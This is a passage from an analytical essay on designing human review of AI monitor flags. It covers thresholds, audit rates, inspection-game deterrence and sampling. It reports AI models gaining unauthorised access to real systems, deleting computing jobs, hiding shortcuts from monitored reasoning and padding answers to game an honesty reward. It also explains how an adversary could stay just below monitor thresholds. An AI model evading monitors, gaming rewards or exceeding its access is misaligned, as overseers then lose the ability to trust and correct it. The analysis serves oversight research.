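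The automated second stage largely determines which few trajectories people see. Anthropic tested it by mixing five records from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and it forwarded four of them. But staff regularly change its filters without measuring how many real problems the new filters remove. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through this system. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage focuses on a list of especially dangerous behaviours, which accidental deletion does not fit well.

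thezvi objects to any arrangement in which some activity is certain to go unread, and would give every output a small random chance of a check, however harmless it looks. He also wants monitors to flag cases where they can't tell what is going on, even if nothing specific looks wrong. That is a reasonable argument for saving some reviewer time for the middle band, because a list of known dangers cannot include a problem that nobody has thought of.

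By thezvi's account, the second stage in the August report cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to unread cases. A filter this strict would reduce the invented company's 1,891 harmless middle-band actions to about 10. If it kept 4 of the 9 harmful ones, four reviewers could read all 14 cases with 30 reviews to spare. They would see 4 harmful actions, slightly more than the 3.4 they reach with the gentler monitor. The strict filter would therefore be better for offline monitoring, but much worse for checking actions before they run, because the system would allow the 5 harmful actions that the filter had dropped. With the gentler monitor, the system could block all 59 unread cases and allow only 1 harmful action.

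One-off investigations can involve more transcripts than a review team could read. After finding a fourth incident in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The search flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At 36 cases a day, one person would have needed about a thousand working years to read them.

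### Matching cases to reviewers

Once a company has chosen which cases to read, it can also benefit from choosing who reads them. Fraud teams have studied this more than AI companies have. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice at a bank, where a model scores a batch of applications, software assigns the highest-scoring ones to analysts at random, and the bank accepts the rest automatically. On the paper's data, a model set to flag 5% of legitimate applications caught 57.9% of the fraudulent ones, so under the usual practice the bank would accept the other 42.1% without review.

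FiFAR is a dataset for testing better methods. It combines synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Some of these analysts rely heavily on the model's score, some consider only a few details, and some wrongly reject older customers more often than younger ones. The 300 test scenarios vary how many cases analysts can take, how evenly the work is spread and how many analysts are absent. Each analyst's limit applies to one batch, such as a day's work, because a team with enough capacity over a month may still have too little on a given day.

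The later fraud study by Alves and colleagues, discussed in the section on thresholds, used the same kind of data with a smaller team. The researchers had only one analyst's decision for each past case, which is realistic because companies rarely pay several people to judge every case. They trained one model on about 2,900 decisions per analyst to predict how likely each analyst was to be right about each case. A solver then looked for the assignment of the whole batch that would produce the highest number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's limit. It found good assignments within a minute.

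An invented example shows why the solver assigns all the cases in a batch together. Two analysts each have time for one more case. Analyst A has a 95% chance of being right about the first case and 90% about the second. Analyst B has a 90% chance on the first but only 60% on the second. If the first case goes to A, who is better at it, B gets the second, and they make an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.8.

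The researchers compared their method with simpler ones under different assumptions about how much worse it is to miss a fraud than to reject a legitimate customer. These are the average costs per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1, when the alert model flagged 5% of legitimate applications:

| Who decides | Miss 88 times as bad | Miss 18 times as bad | Miss 3.5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
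| Nobody: reject every alert | 0.96 | 4.79 | 23.95 |
| A model decides every alert | 0.96 | 4.58 | 14.08 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 0.80 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Whoever is likeliest to be right and still has time | 0.84 | 3.63 | 11.13 |
| The researchers' method | 0.79 | 3.4 | 10.2 |

In the middle column, the method's cost is 15% lower than that of random assignment. The method in the fourth row trains a separate model for each analyst, so some of the advantage over it may come from predicting all the analysts' errors with one model rather than from the solver.

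The left-hand column is the most relevant to AI monitoring and has the least encouraging results. The method did no better there than random assignment, and the model's predictions of who would be right were worse than chance. When the alert model flagged more cases, the method beat random assignment at this ratio by 0.74 to 0.87, perhaps because it could still choose well which cases to leave to the automated classifier. At the invented company, a miss is 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, which is even further in the direction where the predictions failed. Unlike people, the simulated analysts also don't get tired or learn to expect harmless cases.

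Choosing a particular reviewer also makes cases wait longer. The study did not measure this delay because it assigned each batch all at once. If the company's six reviewers split into two teams of three, each with its own queue and half the cases, each team has spare capacity for only 6.5 cases a day, and the average time per case doubles from about half an hour to about an hour. With a separate queue for each reviewer, the average is nearly three hours. A specialist queue is worth this delay when ordinary reviewers would often be wrong, such as on biology questions. For most cases, any free reviewer should take the next one.

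If a company matches cases to reviewers, it has to judge the reviewers carefully, because the best one may get the hardest cases and end up with the worst record. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies fresh data for the model that assigns the work. They also advise training the automated classifier on all cases, not only those it normally decides, because it has to decide the others when reviewers are absent.

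### Cases that nobody reaches

A case that nobody reads needs a default outcome, as does a hold that nobody answers. The system can fail open and run the action, fail closed and refuse it, or let the request expire, in which case the agent has to ask again or do without.

When nobody reads a case, the company is in the same position as one with no reviewers, so it should use the single threshold of about 0.5%. Its daily costs for two groups of unread cases show how much this choice matters. The right-hand column uses the earlier backup costs (ten cents to copy, $500 to undo) and assumes that someone notices all the damage.

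| Unread cases | Chance of harm | Fail open | Fail closed | Allow with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59, after the stronger monitor | 7.8% | $45,800 | $2,700 | $2,300 |
| 1,856, without the stronger monitor | 0.5% | $87,900 | $92,400 | $4,600 |

After the stronger monitor removes most of the harmless cases, failing open costs about 17 times as much as failing closed. Without that monitor, the two cost nearly the same and both are poor choices. Allowing the actions with a backup is then far better, as long as the harm is reversible. If one harmful change in five goes unnoticed, a backup is still the better choice for the 1,856 cases, but for the 59 it costs about $11,000, so the company should block those.

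A single default is therefore wrong for some part of almost any queue. A company can choose a default for each type of action, just as it sets separate thresholds for them. It might refuse unread requests to send data outside the company, let unread edits to a backed-up folder go ahead, and call someone at home about an urgent security fix. Anthropic chose to fail closed for some of its riskiest training environments, pausing them after the incidents of summer 2026. At the end of August, some were still waiting for a manual review.

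Expiry suits requests that can go out of date. Suppose an agent asks at ten to delete a list of old branches, and a reviewer approves at four. By then a colleague may have added new work to one of the branches. An approval should cover only the situation the reviewer saw, so the agent has to check again and make a new request if anything has changed.

However, expired requests often come back. Suppose four reviewers read 144 cases a day, the other requests expire, and agents resubmit half of those the next day. With 203 new cases a day, the daily queue settles at about 262 requests, of which 118 expire. The reviewers do no less useful work than they would without resubmissions, but twice as many requests go unread, and a manager who counts them will overestimate how many new reviewers the company needs. Counting resubmitted requests separately avoids this.

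When a monitor checks actions that have already run, the company can't block the ones no one has reviewed. It can still keep the backup until someone reads the flag, and limit what that agent may do in the meantime.

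## Adversaries who stay just below the threshold

So far, the example of the invented company has assumed that nobody tries to influence the scores of harmful actions. But someone who knows the lower threshold and can influence the score has a reason to keep it just below that threshold, where the system allows actions without review.

### How people behave near a known line

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Breaking up deposits to avoid this report is called structuring. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime unit, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days. Congress made structuring a crime in the 1980s, but it remains common. About 1.31 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023 related to it, according to ABA Banking Journal. Prosecutions are much rarer,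 with 787 cases between 2009 and 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News.

Those reports count suspicions, so they don't show how many people changed their behaviour. Cryptocurrency trades provide better evidence. In 2020, some countries required exchanges to check a customer's identity only for trades of at least 1,000 dollars or euros, while others required checks on everyone. *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) found an unusual number of trades just below the threshold on exchanges where it applied, but not on exchanges that checked everyone. When the British Virgin Islands introduced such a threshold during the study, the share of trades just below it rose there but not on unregulated exchanges.

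Nershi puts most estimates at two to three times the expected number of trades. But the paper's formula divides the excess by the number expected in a single $10 bin, and the range below the threshold covers ten bins, so the excess may be closer to 20–30%. The checks cost customers nothing and happened only once, so even a weak incentive can shift behaviour.

To stay just below a threshold, people also need some control over the number being measured. Nershi cites tax studies in which incomes cluster just below the level where a higher rate begins, especially among the self-employed, who have more control over what they report. A user who immediately sees what a monitor blocks has more control over the score than an agent that never learns its scores.

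A fixed threshold can also become outdated. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, according to the US congressional watchdog GAO. That adjustment would have cut the number of cash reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90%. Law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4% of the reports filed over the decade to 2023.

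Besides the reporting thresholds, banks set their own confidential thresholds for alerts. Many also investigate samples of transactions that fell just short of an alert threshold, a practice called below-the-line testing. If the samples contain real cases, the threshold is too high. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) studies Spar Nord, a Danish bank whose additional rules can flag transactions below its thresholds.

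### The inspection game

How many cases to sample is an old question in arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals that could come from a banned nuclear test. The other side knows about this limit and chooses when to break the agreement.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simpler version. Suppose an adversary gains G from a violation that nobody notices and loses L if caught. The inspector audits a share a of cases, and an audit of a violation detects it with probability d. The adversary's expected gain is:

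(1 − a·d) · G − a·d · L

This is negative, so the violation isn't worth attempting, when:

a·d > G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 9, the chance of detection has to exceed 10%. If reviewers catch only half of the violations they audit, the company has to audit just over 20% of cases. The last column below uses the 13.6% catch rate of testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

| Loss if caught, for a gain of 1 | Detection needed | Audit rate if reviewers catch half | Audit rate if reviewers catch 13.6% |
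|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | Not achievable |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 74% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 7% |

False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish people who follow the rules. If reviewers wrongly accuse 5% of the honest people they audit, and the penalty is the same, the 20% in the table rises to about 22%.

Audits must also be unpredictable to the people they are meant to deter. Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In the model, passengers are indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine, and the fines should then just cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's inspection rate was about right by this formula, but the fines covered only about half the cost. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, so the passengers the system most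 needed to deter were less likely to be inspected than the average passenger.

A company can still announce that it carries out random audits, and at what rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a model in which an inspector who commits to a random schedule does better than one who decides each day. The adversary then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, but is no longer deterred after the last one. A fixed quota of audits is therefore weak if outsiders can tell when it has run out. Deciding independently whether to audit each case avoids this problem, but the workload then varies from day to day.

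Von Stengel also shows that the best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. An inspector can therefore use it without knowing what earlier checks missed. This is useful for a company running an AI monitor, which doesn't know what its own checks missed.

### Whether an AI system can be deterred

Audits deter only people who know about them, think ahead and have something to lose. A person misusing a chatbot may meet all these conditions, although losing an account matters little if opening another is easy. A scientist with verified access to less restricted models has more to lose.

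Deterrence doesn't work on an agent that misunderstands its instructions, because its violations are unintentional. If it takes "clean up old branches" to include the shared copies, a higher audit rate won't stop it from deleting them. Auditing such cases is useful mainly for finding mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that an agent willing to knowingly break a rule is less likely to do so if it expects to be observed. In an example published by OpenAI, a model told not to write code considers doing it anyway, then reasons that people will be able to see the code running and decides to comply. This is a single example, and the model was considering visibility rather than a penalty. It is only mildly reassuring, since the model might have broken the rule if it had expected nobody to look.

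Nobody knows what G and L are for an AI model, or whether the terms apply to it. Suppose a model did value future chances to do the same thing, and being caught would end them. With nine more chances ahead, L is nine times G, and the probability of detection has to exceed 10% to deter it. With one more chance, the probability has to exceed 50%. Deterrence would weaken as the model approached its retirement date, just when a company might be paying less attention to it. If a single action offered a gain larger than everything the model could lose, no practical audit rate would be enough, so such actions need restrictions that don't depend on a score.

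Catching deliberate misconduct helps the company even if it deters nothing. Copies of a model share the same weights, so one confirmed case is evidence about all of them. Suppose the three harmful actions that score low each day at the invented company all come from one tendency in one model. After the first confirmed case, the company can shut the model down or retrain it, which saves $30,000 for each day the model would otherwise have kept running.

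### Random audits below the band

Finding that first case costs about $650,000. About one in 33,000 of the company's low-scoring actions is harmful, and reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they read, so they have to read about 65,000 actions, at $10 per review, to catch one on average.

If the company audits 2% of its 98,000 low-scoring actions, it spends $19,600 a day and expects the first detection after about 33 days. The search pays for itself if the model would otherwise have run for at least another 22 days. Auditing 20% costs ten times as much per day but takes a tenth of the time, so the expected cost of finding the problem is the same and the model does much less damage before it is detected. This is a reason to audit heavily for a short time after introducing a new model, then less. If the model has no such tendency, the company's money buys only reassurance and a better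 estimate of what its monitor misses.

A stronger monitor can screen a 2% sample before reviewers see it, which would cost $39 a day at two cents a check. If it had the same error rates as in the middle band, it would flag about 98 actions a day, which reviewers could read for $980. The expected cost of a detection would fall from $650,000 to about $38,000. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because any harmful actions in the sample have already evaded one monitor and may well evade another. Some sampled actions should therefore go straight to reviewers, with no model choosing which ones.

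Random audits are more likely to reach an adversary who spreads harm over many actions. If each of 50 steps has an independent 2% chance of an audit, there is a 64% chance that auditors look at one or more of them. If a reviewer has only a 50% chance of recognising a harmful step, the chance of catching the adversary falls to about 39%. That is still enough to deter someone who, if caught, would lose more than about one and a half times what the whole series of steps would gain. But about half the time, auditors look at none of the first 34 steps, so much of the harm may happen before any audit.

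A small step can look innocent by itself. Reading the whole session whenever the system draws a step from it would help, but at this sampling rate the company would have to read nearly two thirds of its 50-step sessions. The company can instead draw fewer sessions and read each one in full.

*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* gives a rule for this choice, derived for an inspector watching two countries. The inspector should concentrate on one country, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort increases the chance of detection by more than the last. If each unit adds less than the last, the inspector should spread the effort over both. A quick look at a long agent record usually reveals little, so the first case seems more likely when a session's steps only make sense together. For actions that are recognisably harmful on their own, such as sending a password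 to an outside address, many short audits are better.

### Undisclosed and randomised thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret takes almost no effort and makes it harder for adversaries to stay just below it. Jensen and colleagues warn that secrecy can create a false sense of security, because bank employees, some of whom have helped criminals launder money, could leak the thresholds. An AI company faces the same risk from its staff and from contractors who configure the monitor.

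A company can keep the threshold secret and still tell users what is forbidden and when the system has refused something. Without that information, users can't correct an honest mistake. Anthropic's experience with the hidden restriction on Fable 5 shows how users react when a company conceals the safeguard itself.

A random threshold gives some protection even if the adversary learns its range. Suppose the invented company picks its lower threshold for each session at random between 0.05% and 0.15%, instead of always using 0.1%. An action with a 0.06% chance of harm then goes to review one time in ten, and an action with a 0.14% chance goes nine times in ten. The adversary no longer gains much by moving from slightly above 0.1% to slightly below it.

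With a random threshold, reviewers see some cases that aren't worth their time and miss some that are. Say the company has 600 actions a day between 0.05% and 0.1%, and 300 between 0.1% and 0.15%, spread evenly within each range. The fixed threshold sends 300 to review, while the random one sends an average of 375, of which 150 come from the lower group. With a perfect reviewer, the extra reviews and extra misses together cost about $375 a day. The change pays for itself if it stops one more harmful action about every four weeks.

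The company should draw one random threshold for each session, because a new draw on every retry would give an agent that was refused another chance at a lenient one. For the most serious actions, the threshold should never go above its normal level. The company can still randomise below that level, which leads to more reviews but no additional misses.

### Adding up scores and limiting total exposure

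A threshold applied to each action separately doesn't take earlier actions into account. The cash reporting rule has this weakness because banks don't have to add up deposits made on different days when deciding whether to file a report. Instead, they have to recognise the pattern. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) describes software that screens deposits by amount and frequency together, and says banks are good at spotting structuring, the practice of splitting up cash to avoid a report.

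With calibrated scores, an AI monitor can add up the probabilities of harm over a session or an account. Fifty actions with a 0.09% chance of harm each fall just below the invented company's 0.1% threshold, but together they amount to 0.045 expected harmful actions, or $450 of expected harm, compared with about $15 for fifty average low-scoring actions. Spending an hour and a half reading the session costs the company $90.

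The sum also grows with harmless work. After about 1,500 average actions, a session would reach the same $450, and reading it would take far longer. The company should divide the sum by the time needed to read the session, or count only recent actions and keep a second, longer-term count for the account.

Fifty slightly raised scores may all come from the same error. If a monitor scores all security work slightly too high, a security engineer will get raised scores all day, and adding them up counts that error fifty times. Reviewers should be able to record this explanation so that the engineer's account doesn't trigger the same alarm the next day. Tracking accounts also means keeping a history of what people did, which reduces their privacy.

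Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that US regulators do not require banks to report a customer just because one or more transactions are near $10,000. Banks must report only if they have some reason to suspect unlawful activity. Similarly, a series of near-threshold monitor scores should lead to a review, not an automatic ban.

A company can also limit how much an agent may do without permission, whatever its monitor scores. It might cap the number of customer records an agent can read in a day, or the money it can spend. This works even if the monitor detects none of the steps, and the company knows the most it can lose before somebody has to approve more. Like the count of refusals, the limit has to cover all the agents working for one account.

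The limits burden people with large, legitimate jobs. If 500 sessions run each day and one in a hundred needs to exceed its limit, reviewers get five requests a day, and reviewing them costs $50. The main difficulty is choosing a limit that ordinary work rarely reaches but that is low enough to prevent serious harm. For some data, such as a small file of passwords, no such limit exists.

A cap also makes deterrence easier by reducing what an adversary can gain. If it reduces G from 1 to 0.25 and L stays at 9, the chance of detection needed to deter the adversary falls from 10% to 2.7%. If reviewers catch half of the attacks they audit, the company needs to audit 5.4% of cases instead of 20%.

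### Looking for a pile-up of scores

If many people adjust their behaviour to a threshold, there will be too many cases just below it and too few just above. Jensen and colleagues developed a test for this in bank transactions, and the same steps work for monitor scores:

1. Count the cases in narrow ranges of the score.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the ranges near the threshold, and use it to estimate what those ranges would normally contain.
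3. Add the excess below the threshold to the shortfall above it.
4. Draw new samples from the data many times and repeat the calculation, to see whether chance could explain the result.

The researchers tried this test on simulated transactions, some of which they had split into smaller ones below the threshold. When they split 0.5% of the transactions, every version of the test detected the splitting. When they split 0.1%, two of the three versions detected it among 250,000 transactions, but none did among 50,000.

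In real data from the bank Spar Nord, the researchers found no evidence that customers were avoiding the bank's thresholds. The bank later dropped one of these thresholds, which allowed a second check. If customers had been staying below it, their transaction sizes should have changed once it was gone, but the researchers found no significant difference in sizes between the month before the change and the same period a year later.

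A pile-up can have innocent causes. Language models often give round scores, so scores may cluster next to a threshold of 0.3 just because the monitor often outputs 0.25. Nershi faced a similar problem and looked for excess trades below 500 and 1,500 dollars or euros, where no rule applied. An AI company can make the same comparison at scores that trigger nothing. It can also move the threshold without announcing it and see whether the pile-up moves too.

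Finding no pile-up is weak evidence of safety. Harmful actions at the invented company make up 0.02% of the total, a fifth of the lowest rate in the simulations. Suppose 400 harmless actions a day normally score just below the threshold. That number varies by about 20 from day to day by chance, so three extra harmful actions would go unnoticed. Even if all three appeared there every day, the company would need about six months of data to distinguish them from chance.

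The test also assumes that offenders stay as close to the threshold as they can. Jensen and colleagues justify this for money laundering on the grounds that each extra transaction costs money and adds risk. An AI agent's extra steps may add almost no expense or risk, so the assumption is less likely to hold for AI agents. An adversary who doesn't know the threshold also has no reason to stay just below it.

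### Low scores that nobody planned

Training can also push a model's harmful behaviour below the threshold, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 80 of 100 attempts, cheats in a way the monitor flags in 15, and cheats in a way the monitor scores low in 5. If the company rewards success and penalises flags, training discourages the 15 and reinforces the other 85, including the 5. The monitor then flags fewer attempts, but nearly all the cheating that remains is the kind it scores low.

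*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) provides evidence of this effect. It describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) according to which signs of them in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run. If all these figures describe the same behaviour, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. (The 61% measures how often words related to such shortcuts appeared, so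 it needn't match the change in the number of shortcuts.)

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The figures can't establish whether the model was in any sense trying to hide something, and selection is enough to explain them.

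Audits may deter an adversary who knows about them, but if training has produced the habit, the company has to change the training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi proposes never training on the signal used to find out whether a model is misbehaving, because under enough pressure, models learn to hide their intentions from whatever the company is checking.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is not enough to follow this rule. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment that penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answers, to test whether it would also use the word less in its reasoning. As the title indicates, pressure on the answer alone can affect the reasoning too. A company that penalises what its monitor flags in a model's actions may therefore also make the model's reasoning less informative.

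Anthropic found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on reasoning, traced the problem to several configuration errors, and has since added technical safeguards. In August 2026, it described a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. During evaluations, this classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

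Ending a task when the monitor flags it could act as a penalty, because a model that can't finish earns no reward. A company could reduce the resulting pressure to avoid being flagged by removing flagged attempts from the training data instead of scoring them as failures. Some pressure would remain, since training would still reward any cheating the monitor missed. Random audits by people can show how much cheating the monitor misses, provided the company doesn't train on the results.

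Measuring these pressures would make it easier to decide which to remove. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for estimating how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more common. Until such measurements are routine, a company can compare training runs with and without a particular penalty, as Google did.

When a company finds that a model has learned to game its checks, training against the flags may remove only the visible part of the problem. During the training of Mythos Preview, the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In February 2026, instead of training against the flags, Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model learned these habits, and changed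 the training environments before continuing.

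## Checking that the arrangement works

A company knows whether a case was harmful only if somebody has examined it. Most low-scoring cases go unexamined, so the company's records leave out most of the monitor's misses. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 20 harmful actions occur at the invented company in one day. Three score too low to enter the middle band, and the stronger monitor clears one more. The reviewers read all 203 cases that reach them that day and judge every one correctly, so they find the other 16. The true miss rate is 20%, but the company's records show a miss rate of zero because they include only the harmful actions the reviewers found.

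Labels from outside the queue help only if they include cases the monitor is likely to miss. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees flagged independently. That is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts Anthropic's flags at roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, and estimates that people review 0.0001% of agent activity or less. If those 50 were a random sample, finding one harmful transcript would suggest about 2,000 among all those flagged. But automated filters pick most of what people see, so this extrapolation isn't valid.

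### Sampling each band at a known rate

The remedy is to read a random sample from every band, record what share of the band it was, and weight each harmful case by the inverse of that share:

estimated harmful cases = Σ (harmful cases found in a band / share of that band read)

Over 20 days, the invented company might read everything in the high band and one in twenty of its middle-band actions:

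| Band | Actions | Share read | Harmful actions found | Weight | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 100% | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Middle | 38,000 | 5% | 9 | 20 | 180 |

The high band's share of the harm is 47% when the weights are applied. Without them, the share would seem to be 95%, and a manager might decide that the middle band hardly mattered. The estimate of 180 is rough because it rests on nine cases, and the true number could plausibly be from about 80 to 340.

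The company has to draw the sample before any later stage removes cases. If it sampled only the actions that the stronger monitor kept, it would never read any of the 1,797 that this monitor clears each day, and weighting the sample could not correct for that. The sample should also include actions that the system blocked automatically. Otherwise the company would never learn that 92 of the 100 daily blocks in the high band are wrong.

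Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the estimate. A reviewer who clears 95% of harmless actions would wrongly label about 95 of the 1,891 harmless ones in the middle-band sample as harmful, while catching four or five of the nine harmful ones. After weighting, the band would seem to contain about 2,000 harmful actions instead of 180. An experienced investigator should therefore re-examine everything the reviewers label harmful, which here is about five cases a day. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the harmful actions that reviewers approved.

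### How little an empty sample rules out

Sampling works poorly in the low band, where harm is rarest. Suppose reviewers read 300 random low-band actions and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the band is harmful, the chance of drawing n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a simple upper limit, known as the rule of three:

upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

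With 300 actions, the upper limit on the harmful share is 1%. The low band contains 98,000 actions a day, so the result is compatible with as many as 980 harmful ones, although the true number is 3.

| Low-band actions read, none harmful | Upper limit on the harm rate | Harmful actions a day at that limit | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 980 | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98 | $30,000 |
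| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 | $300,000 |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they read. If they catch only half, each limit doubles.

The middle row is still useful because 3,000 clean results are good evidence that the low band's average chance of harm is not above 0.1%. Above that rate, the company would do better to have a perfect reviewer read the whole band. But at seven random audits a day, collecting 3,000 results would take more than a year, and the traffic would probably have changed by then.

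Reviewers cannot show that the true number is as low as 3 with any sample they could realistically read. They would have to read 98,000 actions without finding any harm, but a sample that large would contain three harmful actions on average.

### Test cases that pass through every stage

The company knows the right answer to each synthetic test case because it built the case. It can therefore use the same cases that keep reviewers alert to measure how often the whole system catches harm. Each case should enter where real traffic enters and go through every stage until somebody makes a decision.

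Suppose the first monitor flags 95% of the test cases, the second stage keeps 89% of those, and the reviewer recognises half of what arrives:

0.95 × 0.89 × 0.50 ≈ 0.42

The system catches 42% of the harmful cases, although a company could truthfully advertise a monitor that flags 95% of them. A perfect first monitor would raise the share caught only to about 45%, while a reviewer who recognised three quarters of the cases would raise it to 63%.

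The rates can be multiplied only if each one was measured on cases that reached that stage through the earlier ones. If the company measured its reviewers on obvious attacks, but the cases that reach them are mostly subtle, the 42% estimate is too high. The company can avoid this problem by running one set of test cases through the whole system and counting how many are caught. If the system catches 42 of 100 cases, the true rate is probably between a third and a half.

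Small losses at each layer of a monitoring system add up. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If harmful cases had to pass through all four layers and each layer passed on 90% of those it received, about a third would never reach a person.

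GovAI found in 2026 that outsiders could not work out a rate like this for any AI company. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring, as far as GovAI knew. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks got through the later filters to a person. GovAI made five recommendations to companies:

1. Publish the share of model output that monitors cover, for each kind of deployment.
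2. Publish the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review.
3. Publish the share of those that the reviewers then escalate.
4. Publish the delay between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble what a real one might look like, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

Anthropic's April test is a small step towards the second of these. Anthropic's second stage forwarded four of five records mixed into a day's traffic, but with only five records, the true forwarding rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

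### Whether test cases resemble real ones

Testers can make a test case realistic by inserting it into genuine work, as Apollo Research did when it tested Claude Code's classifier (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). The inserted failures varied in severity. The repeat test, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, included a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, because a developer who sees every attack might fix only those.

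The drop in misses from 12% to 7% covers both the held-out attacks and those that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. For the held-out set alone, Anthropic gives only the changes: about half of the earlier misses caught, and about 2% of the earlier catches lost. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss:

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

That is close to the overall figure, so the improvement probably extends to unfamiliar attacks. But the same trade would have increased misses on a type of attack that the old classifier missed less than about 4% of the time.

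Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Those differences don't necessarily make real cases easier to catch. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of the real actions that overstepped a request but only 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks. The two sets contained different kinds of harm, so this doesn't prove that synthetic cases are easier. But a company that tests its monitor mostly on data theft will learn little about how often it misjudges consent.

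The result also depends on what counts as a miss. Apollo asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when somebody is about to run or publish it. A monitor that allows the change but blocks its publication fails under the first rule and passes under the second, so the company should choose the rule before it runs the test.

Language models can produce test cases in bulk. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 records of agents misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research. One model wrote each record, and another judged whether it looked real. The process repeated until the record passed, adding details such as tool errors and recoveries. This removes crude giveaways, but it only shows that the record looks real to a language model. A company can also mix test cases with real ones and ask reviewers to pick out the fakes. If the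 reviewers do better than chance, their detection rate on the test cases is probably higher than it would be on real ones.

Recorded incidents make realistic tests, but there are few of them. Anthropic ran its monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. Claude Code's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents, which is compatible with a true blocking rate of anywhere from about 10% to 99%. New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the most worrying incident because they accepted the model's mistaken argument that everything around it was simulated.

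Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one. A test set built from past incidents and what staff can imagine will always have gaps like this, which is the main reason to keep reading random samples even though reviewers find so little in them.

### When the traffic never reaches the monitor

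A monitor's measured error rates don't apply to traffic that bypasses it. Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to talk to its models and give feedback. From May 2025 until April 2026, its bioweapons classifiers did not run on these conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

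A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Some users have good reasons to work without blocking, such as testing what a model can do. But with logging off too, nobody received any sign of a problem, because a record with no flags looks the same whether the traffic is harmless or the monitor is off.

Here the contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the absence of flags could have revealed the fault. If working classifiers had flagged only one exchange in 100,000, Anthropic would have seen about four flags a day, and even a week without any would have been suspicious. Sending a daily test case through the contractors' route would have been a more reliable check and could have revealed the fault within a day. Blocking and logging should also have separate switches.

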